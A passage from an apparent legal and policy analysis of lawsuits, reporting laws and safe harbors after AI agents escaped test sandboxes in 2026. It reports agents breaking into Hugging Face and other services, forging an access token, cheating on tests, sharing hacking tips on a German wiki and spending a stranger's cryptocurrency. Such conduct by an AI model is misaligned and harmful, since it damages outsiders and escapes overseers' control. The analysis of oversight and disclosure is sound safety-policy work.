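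Knowledge will be harder to prove. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegations that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The agents' written reasoning supports the first allegation, if a court accepts that software can know something. To prove the second, LASST would need evidence of which employees or officers understood the May and June warnings, and by OpenAI's own account the knowledge was scattered.

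LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't use the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its agents, rather than the company, attacked Hugging Face.

Section 1714.46 prevents a defendant from blaming the AI for acting autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove its claim. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It may also deny that it *knew* about the access, which is different from blaming the AI. The section should therefore be most useful in a negligence case, where it prevents the developer from arguing that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, and less useful for a claim that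 requires knowledge. OpenAI may also argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face, and that LASST chose to spend its own time on the consequences.

LASST's second argument depends less on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI and other technology companies had published a letter urging organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority, and LASST argues that it is fundamentally unfair for OpenAI to make others pay for the harms of its own unsafe decisions. Courts have disagreed about what "unfair" means in this law, so a judge would have more freedom in ruling on this argument, which makes the outcome less certain for LASST.

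LASST's suit seeks an injunction and attorneys' fees, but not damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under the Unfair Competition Law. The injunction would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, directly or through its agents, and from unlawful or unfair business practices. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

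The ban on knowing access may not do that. It forbids something that is already illegal, and an unnoticed escape would not violate it. Judges also dislike orders that simply tell a defendant to obey the law, because the defendant can't tell exactly what will put it in contempt. A court could more easily enforce an order that required the defendant to test the sandbox from inside before each series of runs, have a person watch the runs, and stop after any outside contact. That order would also cover accidents.

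OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit", according to Constantin. LASST also helped bring a wider suit in November. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

### The attorney general's suit

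California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on November 16. His office had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta does not have to show that the state lost money, so he avoids LASST's problem with standing.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told him it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of obstructing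 the investigation and answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages.

Bonta's first claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Classic examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers, but California courts have applied the claim more broadly. In 2017, an appeals court upheld most of a judgment requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta similarly says that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that people who use computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

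OpenAI can reply that a break-in at a private company does not interfere with a public right. It can also argue that a nuisance order is meant to remove a continuing danger, and that it has already fixed the problem. Bonta's best answer to both arguments is the long list of alleged incidents. Courts elsewhere have worried that nuisance could displace the rest of tort law, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a manufacturer's opioid sales. A California judge would have more support for extending nuisance law, but covering this case would still be a large extension.

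Bonta's second claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is partly about deception. He alleges that OpenAI assured users and the public that it used secure sandboxes and robust monitoring, then failed to follow its own policies. This looks like the stronger claim because it depends on what OpenAI promised and did, and doesn't require a new theory of nuisance. But liability for broken promises may encourage companies to say less about safety, since a laboratory with an equally weak sandbox that made no promises would not have deceived anyone.

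California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants an injunction, abatement (an order to stop the harm), disgorgement (giving up profits from the wrongful conduct) and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state also seeks monetary damages, according to Barmann (2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*), but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, penalties and other equitable relief. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face.

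The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty escapes at $2,500 each would cost OpenAI $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. If the court instead counted misleading statements to individual customers, 100,000 of them would cost $250 million. A large count has precedent in a 2022 decision by a California appeals court, which upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

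Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and that it would continue to work with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both California cases are at an early stage, with no reported ruling on the merits.

### Pressure from other states and the FTC

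Earlier, on August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records, including those on earlier intrusions and employees' safety complaints, and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them in a controlled and responsible way.

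The letter is not a court order, so OpenAI could legally continue testing. The demand to keep records has more force because, if the states sue and OpenAI has destroyed relevant material, a judge can punish it or let the jury assume the material would have hurt its case. The request to stop testing is understandable after an escape, but a long halt would leave OpenAI knowing less about models that it might still release. A condition on restarting, such as an outside check of the sandbox, would protect third parties while letting OpenAI learn more than it would under a long halt.

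Florida, one of the 15 states, was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Its June complaint includes claims of negligence and strict liability and names Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, Lotz reports. These claims concern a product that people used, so a ruling would not necessarily apply to an internal test.

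Bot Mutiny notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law. The FTC can act against unfair practices, which by statute must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This test resembles Hand's comparison, but the FTC doesn't need a victim who is willing to sue. To act over a break-in at another business, it would have to connect the break-in to an injury to consumers, such as the exposure of their data.

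### Contracts and insurance

When an outside evaluator runs a test, its contract with the developer usually affects who finally pays. The contract may include an indemnity (a promise by one party to cover the other's losses) or a cap on what one party can owe the other. Neither term binds the victim, who can sue both the evaluator and the developer.

Suppose a victim proves $2 million in financial losses. The jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the evaluator, which left a connection open, and 30 percent to the developer, which failed to monitor its model. In California, the victim can collect all its economic damages from either of them, and it will probably choose the developer, which has more money. The developer would then seek reimbursement from the evaluator for the evaluator's 70 percent share.

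| Contract between developer and evaluator | Developer finally pays | Evaluator finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about such losses | $600,000 | $1.4 million |
| Evaluator's liability capped at its $500,000 fee | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Developer indemnifies evaluator for everything | $2 million | $0 |
| Evaluator indemnifies developer for everything | $0 | $2 million, if it has the money |

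The last arrangement is the worst for safety because the developer, which chooses the model and decides which safeguards to remove, would have little financial reason to be careful. A small evaluator might also go bankrupt, leaving the developer to pay after all. It makes more sense for each party to pay for what it controls, with the evaluator responsible for the network and the developer for the model and its instructions. The contract should also specify who verifies the isolation, to prevent a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular.

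Insurance can cover either party's liability for negligence, and a victim's own cyber policy may pay for its cleanup. The victim's insurer can then usually sue the developer to recover what it paid, even if the victim would rather not sue. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still legally unsettled, which makes such policies hard to price.

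California forbids insurers to cover losses from an insured's willful acts. A victim who wants money therefore has a reason to allege negligence rather than a deliberate break-in, because proving that the break-in was willful could prevent the insurer from paying. LASST does not have this problem because it wants an injunction. The state also forbids insurance for penalties that its attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI would have to pay those itself.

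### Why a victim may not sue

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, made public demands instead of suing. He asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build defenses, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

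A lawsuit would be a poor way to get either the $100 million or the records. A court would award Hugging Face only the losses the company could prove, which may be far below $100 million. It could order OpenAI to hand over the records as evidence, but would probably keep the sensitive parts confidential, and Delangue wants researchers everywhere to be able to study them. OpenAI's lawyers could also demand Hugging Face's internal records and question its staff about how the agents got so far. The two companies also do business with each other and work in the same field, so a lawsuit could damage a relationship both use.

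Some other victims don't sue because they don't know that anything happened, and many lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If a student wrote the worm, winning may be pointless because the student can't pay damages, and the university may argue that the worm wasn't part of the student's work.

Hugging Face can still change its mind and sue. It has two years from discovering the damage to do so under the CFAA, until July 2028, and three years under California's hacking law.

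## What must be disclosed after an escape, to whom and how fast

Security researchers have debated since the 1980s when to disclose flaws in other people's products, but they have much less experience disclosing that their own experiment broke into someone's computer.

### From a hotline to a 90-day deadline

Morris's anonymous warning failed partly because it traveled over the network his worm was clogging. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The center ran a 24-hour emergency hotline. It also collected reports of software flaws, passed them privately to the makers and usually published an advisory once there was a fix.

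Researchers have reason to wait before publishing a software flaw, because publication helps attackers and only the maker can repair most software. But makers sometimes left flaws unfixed for months because nobody outside knew about them, and attackers could find the same flaws themselves. In the 1990s, many researchers therefore posted everything they found on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, so that owners could at least switch off a dangerous program and makers would be embarrassed into fixing it.

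The compromise was to set deadlines for publishing flaws. Since 2000, CERT/CC has normally published a flaw 45 days after it was first reported, whether or not the maker has a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014 to look for serious flaws, allows 90 days. If the maker meets that deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. The extra time may not be enough, since Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

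Both organizations move faster if attackers are already using a flaw. Project Zero then gives the maker seven days instead of 90, because the people most likely to abuse the flaw already know about it.

### Warning victims while the experiment is still running

Most of the reasons for delaying disclosure don't apply after an escape. The intruder is already inside, so telling the victim doesn't help an attacker, and the victim can act at once by disconnecting a machine or canceling a password. If OpenAI had applied CERT/CC's 45-day delay when it linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, 2026, Hugging Face wouldn't have heard about it until September 3.

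OpenAI reported the flaw in its package service to the maker, JFrog, on July 6, and told Hugging Face about the intrusion on the day it made the connection. The two disclosures can conflict if a full account to the victim would reveal an unrepaired flaw in a third company's product. The researcher can usually avoid this by telling the victim which accounts and files the agent reached, but not how it escaped the sandbox.

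A researcher whose worm escapes has a harder problem because she doesn't know who the victims are. She has to warn everyone quickly, because a worm that doubles every 37 minutes, as Code Red did, grows more than a thousandfold in about six hours. Her warning should explain how to recognize and stop the worm, and include a telephone number in case the network is down.

Fast notices will contain mistakes and gaps. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its first account on July 21 and by July 30 had disclosed that the agents had also accessed four other services. That seems a good reason to keep the first notice short and correct it later. A company that waits until it understands everything leaves the other victims uninformed.

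### Publishing the code or the transcript

Researchers can warn victims without publishing the program that attacked them. In November 1988, officials at the National Computer Security Center asked Purdue University to remove descriptions of how the Morris worm worked from its computers. The officials feared that people would copy the worm, while the researchers who had analyzed it thought administrators needed to know how it worked. The MIT team published a detailed description that gave defenders most of what they needed but didn't include a program anyone could run.

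The Slammer worm is the best evidence for holding back attack code. David Litchfield, who found the flaw it used, had shown sample attack code at a conference in 2002, after Microsoft released its patch. When the worm appeared, he said its author seemed to have used his code as a template. The sample may only have saved some time, since a capable programmer could have written the attack from the patch alone, but a description of the flaw would have served defenders nearly as well.

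Unlike worm code, the transcript of an AI agent's run doesn't attack anything by itself, but it may contain stolen passwords, private data, the victim's name and a working method that another agent could follow. After finding its three incidents, Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the run in which Claude uploaded a malicious package, and withheld the others to protect the organizations affected. OpenAI published anonymized summaries sorted by type of activity, such as bypassing access controls or using exposed credentials, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

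A summary leaves readers dependent on the company's interpretation. Anthropic's view that its incidents were mainly operational failures rests on what the models believed at each step, which readers can check only in the transcripts. Deleting passwords, names and attack commands would leave most of the reasoning intact, so redaction is better than withholding everything. If material is too sensitive even after redaction, an outside reviewer can read the originals. Anthropic was discussing this with METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

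In 2025, Project Zero began naming the affected maker and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while holding back the technical description until later. An evaluator could follow this precedent by announcing on the first day that an escape had happened and publishing the method after the repairs.

### Breach laws apply to the victim

Every US state requires by law that organizations holding certain personal data notify the people affected when someone acquires it without permission. When OpenAI's agents copied data from Hugging Face, any duty to notify Hugging Face's customers therefore fell on Hugging Face. The intruder has no corresponding duty to tell the organization it broke into.

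Since January 1, 2026, California's version has given the holder 30 days from discovery to disclose a breach. It covers listed types of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, or a username with its password. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any information about an identifiable person. The organization in charge of the data has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

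In both cases, the reporting deadline is counted from when the holder finds out. Two of Anthropic's victims knew nothing until Anthropic told them on July 27, so under the GDPR they would have had until July 30 to report any breach it covered.

OpenAI may have had its own duty to disclose the data that its agents leaked from ChatGPT. On September 25 it said the agents had exposed 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say when they had posted the images or whether any identified real people, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). Under the GDPR, a photograph of a recognizable user is personal data, but an invented landscape with nothing attached to it probably isn't. California's narrower list of covered data would leave out most ordinary photographs.

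### Does SB 53 cover an intrusion that injures nobody?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closer to an escape law. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so it was in force during all the incidents of that summer. Frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

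The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

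A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the developer's control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both, but nobody has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion, so the attack doesn't fit the category for catastrophic harm. Because nobody was injured, it doesn't fit the categories for stolen weights or loss of control either.

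On deception, the only remaining issue, a state prosecutor could point out that on June 26 an agent gave OpenAI's package service a forged access token and received administrator rights in return. OpenAI could answer that the law concerns models that mislead the people in charge of them, whereas a forged token fools software. It could also say that a hacking test with the safeguards off is designed to elicit this behavior. The second answer is weak because OpenAI had told its agents to attack one target through one specified flaw.

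The increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to prove, because breaking out of a sandbox to cheat on a test is far from killing 50 people. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the capabilities its agents showed "represent a critical shift in the security landscape", which sounds like an admission that the danger had grown.

So SB 53 can cover an incident that injures nobody, but only if the model deceived its developer. What the model did to outsiders matters little for this category. Anthropic's incidents almost certainly fall outside it, because its models broke into three organizations but did not deceive Anthropic, which had given them false information. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, went slightly further, saying that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events" (Nolan, 2026,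 *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

Even a broad reading of SB 53 wouldn't have ensured that Hugging Face was warned. OpenAI discovered the takeover of the package service on July 5. If that was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had until July 20 to report it, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other government bodies but has no duty to tell victims. SB 53 also exempts these reports from California's public records law, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one. The office will publish anonymized totals once a year, beginning in 2027.

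### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late for any of these incidents. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That description fits the 2026 escapes well. But Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing, and the final law follows California's definitions closely, so it will probably have the same gap.

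The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The deadlines Nolan attributes to it, 15 days or two for the most severe incidents, come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has refused to sign. The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, all counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

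An incident counts as serious under the Act only if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last category is the most likely to cover a break-in. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so stealing personal data could qualify, but a theft of only source code and passwords fits the definition poorly.

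The Act also excludes models used only for research before they go on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. If that was a reportable breach, OpenAI had until July 25 to report it. Anthropic found its incidents on July 24, so its report would have been due on July 29, the day before it told the public.

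In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a different incident, on a German wiki, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. The report doesn't prove that OpenAI had a duty to file it, since a cautious company may report an incident even when it doubts that it has to.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets the shortest deadline: since September 11, 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had 24 hours to give the authorities an early warning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident affecting a product's security. For a flaw like the one in OpenAI's package service, that duty would fall on JFrog as the maker, not on OpenAI. The duty to report a flaw also depends on evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited it without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether that includes an AI agent that attacks a server belonging to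 the company running the agent.

| Rule | Reporting duty in force | Trigger | First deadline | July attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California data-breach law | Yes; 30-day limit since January 1, 2026 | Listed personal data acquired without permission | 30 days, to the people affected | Duty on Hugging Face, if agents took listed data |
| GDPR | Since 2018 | Breach of personal data | 72 hours, to a regulator | Duty on Hugging Face, if the breach put people at risk |
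| SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Arguable, only because agents deceived OpenAI's controls |
| RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours | Not in force |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2, 2025 | Serious incident | Two to 15 days under the Code | Arguable for GPT-5.6 Sol's part |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Since September 11, 2026 | Exploited flaw or severe incident in a product | 24 hours | Not in force; duty would fall on the product's maker |

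None of the AI laws in the table covers a student whose worm escapes, because she hasn't trained a large model. Ordinary negligence law may cover her. Under a traditional American rule, someone who discovers that she has created an unreasonable danger must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if she was blameless until then. For a worm, that would surely include warning people. The rule concerns physical harm, so it clearly applies to a worm in a hospital, but much less clearly to one that only wastes office workers' time.

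### How many days it took in 2026

OpenAI's timeline below starts with the first break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic has said only that its earliest incidents date from April, so each of its day counts is a range, with the lower number counted from April 30 and the higher from April 1.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in | July 11 (day 0) | April (day 0) |
| Developer connects it to its own models | July 20 (day 9), after an alert on July 19 | July 24 (day 85 to 114) |
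| Notice to victims | July 20 (day 9) | July 27 (day 88 to 117) |
| First publication | July 21 (day 10) | July 30 (day 91 to 120) |

Anthropic took at least 85 days to identify the incidents and three more to notify the victims. It found the incidents on a Friday and wrote to the victims on Monday. That is a long wait when stolen credentials are involved, and a 24-hour rule would have been reasonable, but it would have shortened a delay of about three months by only two days. At the end of July, the company was still trying to reach the third organization.

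Starting OpenAI's count on July 11 is also generous, because its agents had already written to Hugging Face accounts on May 26. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July attack, and described that activity 92 days after it happened, in the technical report it published on August 26.

Almost all the legal deadlines start at discovery, so they don't shorten the longest delay, which comes before it. Worse, they give developers a reason not to search old transcripts. A duty to review the logs of every high-risk test within, say, a week would help victims more than cutting a reporting deadline from 15 days to three. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by the day after the review began, so such a review is feasible for a large developer.

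### More than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

OpenAI found many more cases after July, and the one on the German wiki damaged its reputation most. For about two months, agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant programming site, to exchange tips on cheating and hacking, and made more than 15,000 edits. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup. Independent researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after a Reuters story, in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

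According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, which it disclosed the next day, and the wiki incident as another instance of "misalignment", meaning that a model had acted against its developer's intentions. The company had previously discussed misalignment in research papers and safety notes. That distinction may help a company organize its staff, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to tell, because the wiki's moderators had to clean up thousands of edits regardless of how OpenAI classified the cause.

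On September 16 OpenAI published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, take it to senior leaders. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving outsiders generally follow a slower schedule, although OpenAI may issue an initial notice first. Private notice to victims needs its own, much shorter deadline, because these cases put other people at risk. Public disclosure can take longer, since the cases take more time to investigate and victims may need time to make repairs first.

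OpenAI notifies outsiders separately, on a rolling basis, starting with cases in which its agents may have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service. It had sent notices to more than 100 organizations by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on June 26, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September and disclosed it about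 16 weeks after it happened.

California's attorney general alleges in a complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

If the allegation is right, at least 53 incidents were unknown to the public in November. Fewer than 53 victims may have been unaware of a break-in, since some incidents may have stayed inside OpenAI's network and the company may have told affected organizations privately. The two figures may also count different things, since one public report can cover many runs. The gap wouldn't necessarily violate SB 53, which requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury or if the incident fits another reportable category.

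### Candor and self-incrimination

OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 to the attorney general's office, and the office then used it in a lawsuit against the company. Other developers will have noticed this. A good incident report records who knew what and when, which is also what a prosecutor or plaintiff most needs to prove.

The US Constitution protects people, but not companies, from having to testify against themselves. OpenAI therefore can't use this protection to refuse a valid subpoena for its records, but an engineer who restarted a test after an alert can refuse to answer questions about that decision. A law could probably still require her to report the escape. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes drivers stop after an accident and give their names, because it served road safety and applied to all drivers, most of whom had committed no crime.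 Three years earlier, the court had let a gambler refuse to register with the tax authorities, because nearly everyone who had to register was breaking the law. Evaluators are much more like drivers than gamblers, so requiring a short report of the time, the systems affected and a contact address should be safe from challenge. Requiring her to describe her own decisions would be more doubtful.

A company may be able to keep some findings of an investigation confidential by having lawyers run it, though not the underlying logs. OpenAI's outside lawyers retained the security firm CrowdStrike to assist them. This approach failed for the bank Capital One in 2020, when a federal court ordered it to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed such a report for business reasons anyway.

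Hiding an incident from investigators can also lead to criminal charges. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission and concealing a felony, after he hid a data breach while the commission was investigating the company's security. Failing to volunteer information is usually not a crime. But the commission is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so an employee of either company who hides an incident from it could face similar charges.

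Lawmakers could bar the use of a report as evidence against the researchers who filed it, while still allowing them to be held liable for the escape. Congress did this in 2022 for the incident reports that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, must file. The underlying facts and original logs can still be used as evidence. Aviation regulators go further and, since the 1970s, have generally not penalized pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a program run by NASA, although accidents and crimes don't qualify.

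SB 53 keeps reports from the public but doesn't stop the state from using one against the developer that wrote it. For an escape, a better rule would bar using the evaluator's first notice as evidence if the evaluator sent it to the victims and the authorities within 24 hours of discovery. An evaluator that sent the notice late or didn't send it to every known victim would lose that protection.

The main objection is that a careless evaluator could keep her admissions from being used against her in court by putting them all in the notice. But the victim would still have the logs and the right to compensation, and might never have learned of the break-in without the notice. The protection would matter more to a lone researcher, whose notice may be the only evidence that the worm was hers, than to OpenAI, whose records would prove most of the same facts.

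## Safe harbors and why an escape usually falls outside them

Most existing safe harbors protect people who look for flaws in computer systems. Whether an evaluator can rely on one after an escape depends on who made the promise, what conduct it covers, what conditions it sets, and who must honor it. The last of these is usually the problem, because the owner of the server that her agent broke into has promised her nothing.

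### A company can speak only for its own computers

GitHub, which hosts software projects, rewards people who report flaws in its products. It promises not to sue them or report them to the police for "accidental or good faith violations" of the program's rules. It also treats research within those rules as authorized under the CFAA and section 502 of the California Penal Code. The authorization probably protects researchers more than the promise not to sue, because a prosecutor can bring a case without the company's approval but would struggle to prove that access was unauthorized if the company had permitted it in writing.

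The company can give this permission because it owns the computers. It warns researchers that it "cannot bind any third party" and will not defend or indemnify them if someone else sues. If a third party takes legal action, the company offers only to make it known that the researcher followed its policy.

An AI developer can likewise let an evaluator attack its model, turn off the model's filters and run it in her own sandbox, but that permission does not extend to a third party's server.

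Even if the escaped agent reached a company with its own safe harbor, the evaluator could not count on protection, because she was not taking part in that company's program or looking for flaws in its products. GitHub also reserves the sole right to decide whether a violation was accidental. HackerOne, which runs such programs for other organizations, recommends that organizations neither decide this alone nor withdraw protection afterwards.

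Before GitHub passes details from a report to another affected company, it gets that company's written commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. This rule is reasonable for a flaw that nobody has exploited, but evaluators should not copy it. The victim of a break-in needs the warning immediately and shouldn't have to give up the right to sue to get it.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

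In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Under its definition, which HackerOne uses almost word for word, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

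An evaluator who tests hacking ability has trouble meeting the first part even before anything escapes, because she wants to know what the model can do and may have no interest in the machine it attacks. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The language fits even less well after an escape. OpenAI's staff did not send agents into Hugging Face to find flaws there, and the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

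The policy was written for people who knowingly enter a computer without permission to find a flaw. An evaluator whose agent escapes by accident generally lacks the intent that the CFAA requires, so she has committed no crime under it and doesn't need the policy's protection. An evaluator who restarts a run after an alert may need that protection, but she will find it hard to argue that she designed the second run to avoid harm.

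The policy also doesn't grant immunity. A later attorney general could withdraw it and charge earlier conduct, usually for up to five years afterward. It doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors, or prevent a victim from suing. British researchers have a similar complaint about informal assurances. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, one describes telling a senior police officer about having entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer answered that prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers told the outlet that nobody can run a business or buy insurance on that basis.

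### Promises written for AI research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes protections for independent researchers who test public AI models. Red teaming, which means attacking a system to test it, may require a researcher to make a model produce forbidden material. This breaks the developer's terms of use, and the developer can then sue her or close her account.

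Longpre and his coauthors divided the safe harbor into two parts. Under the legal part, a developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under the technical part, it promises not to suspend the researcher's account for such work. Without the technical part, a developer could keep its promise not to sue and still end the research by closing the account. They suggested that developers let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who gets research access, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

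But a strict ban on suspending evaluators' accounts would be dangerous during an escape. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, cutting off the evaluator's account may be the fastest way to stop it. A technical safe harbor should let the developer suspend the account immediately whenever an agent reaches outside systems, and let the evaluator appeal afterward.

A 2025 successor by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, dealt mainly with reporting. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, disclosure programs that cover more than ordinary security bugs and include a safe harbor, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. Such a system might have helped in 2026, when several organizations separately learned that test agents attack outsiders. But the proposed safe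 harbor would protect the person who reports the model's behavior and would not address a third party's losses.

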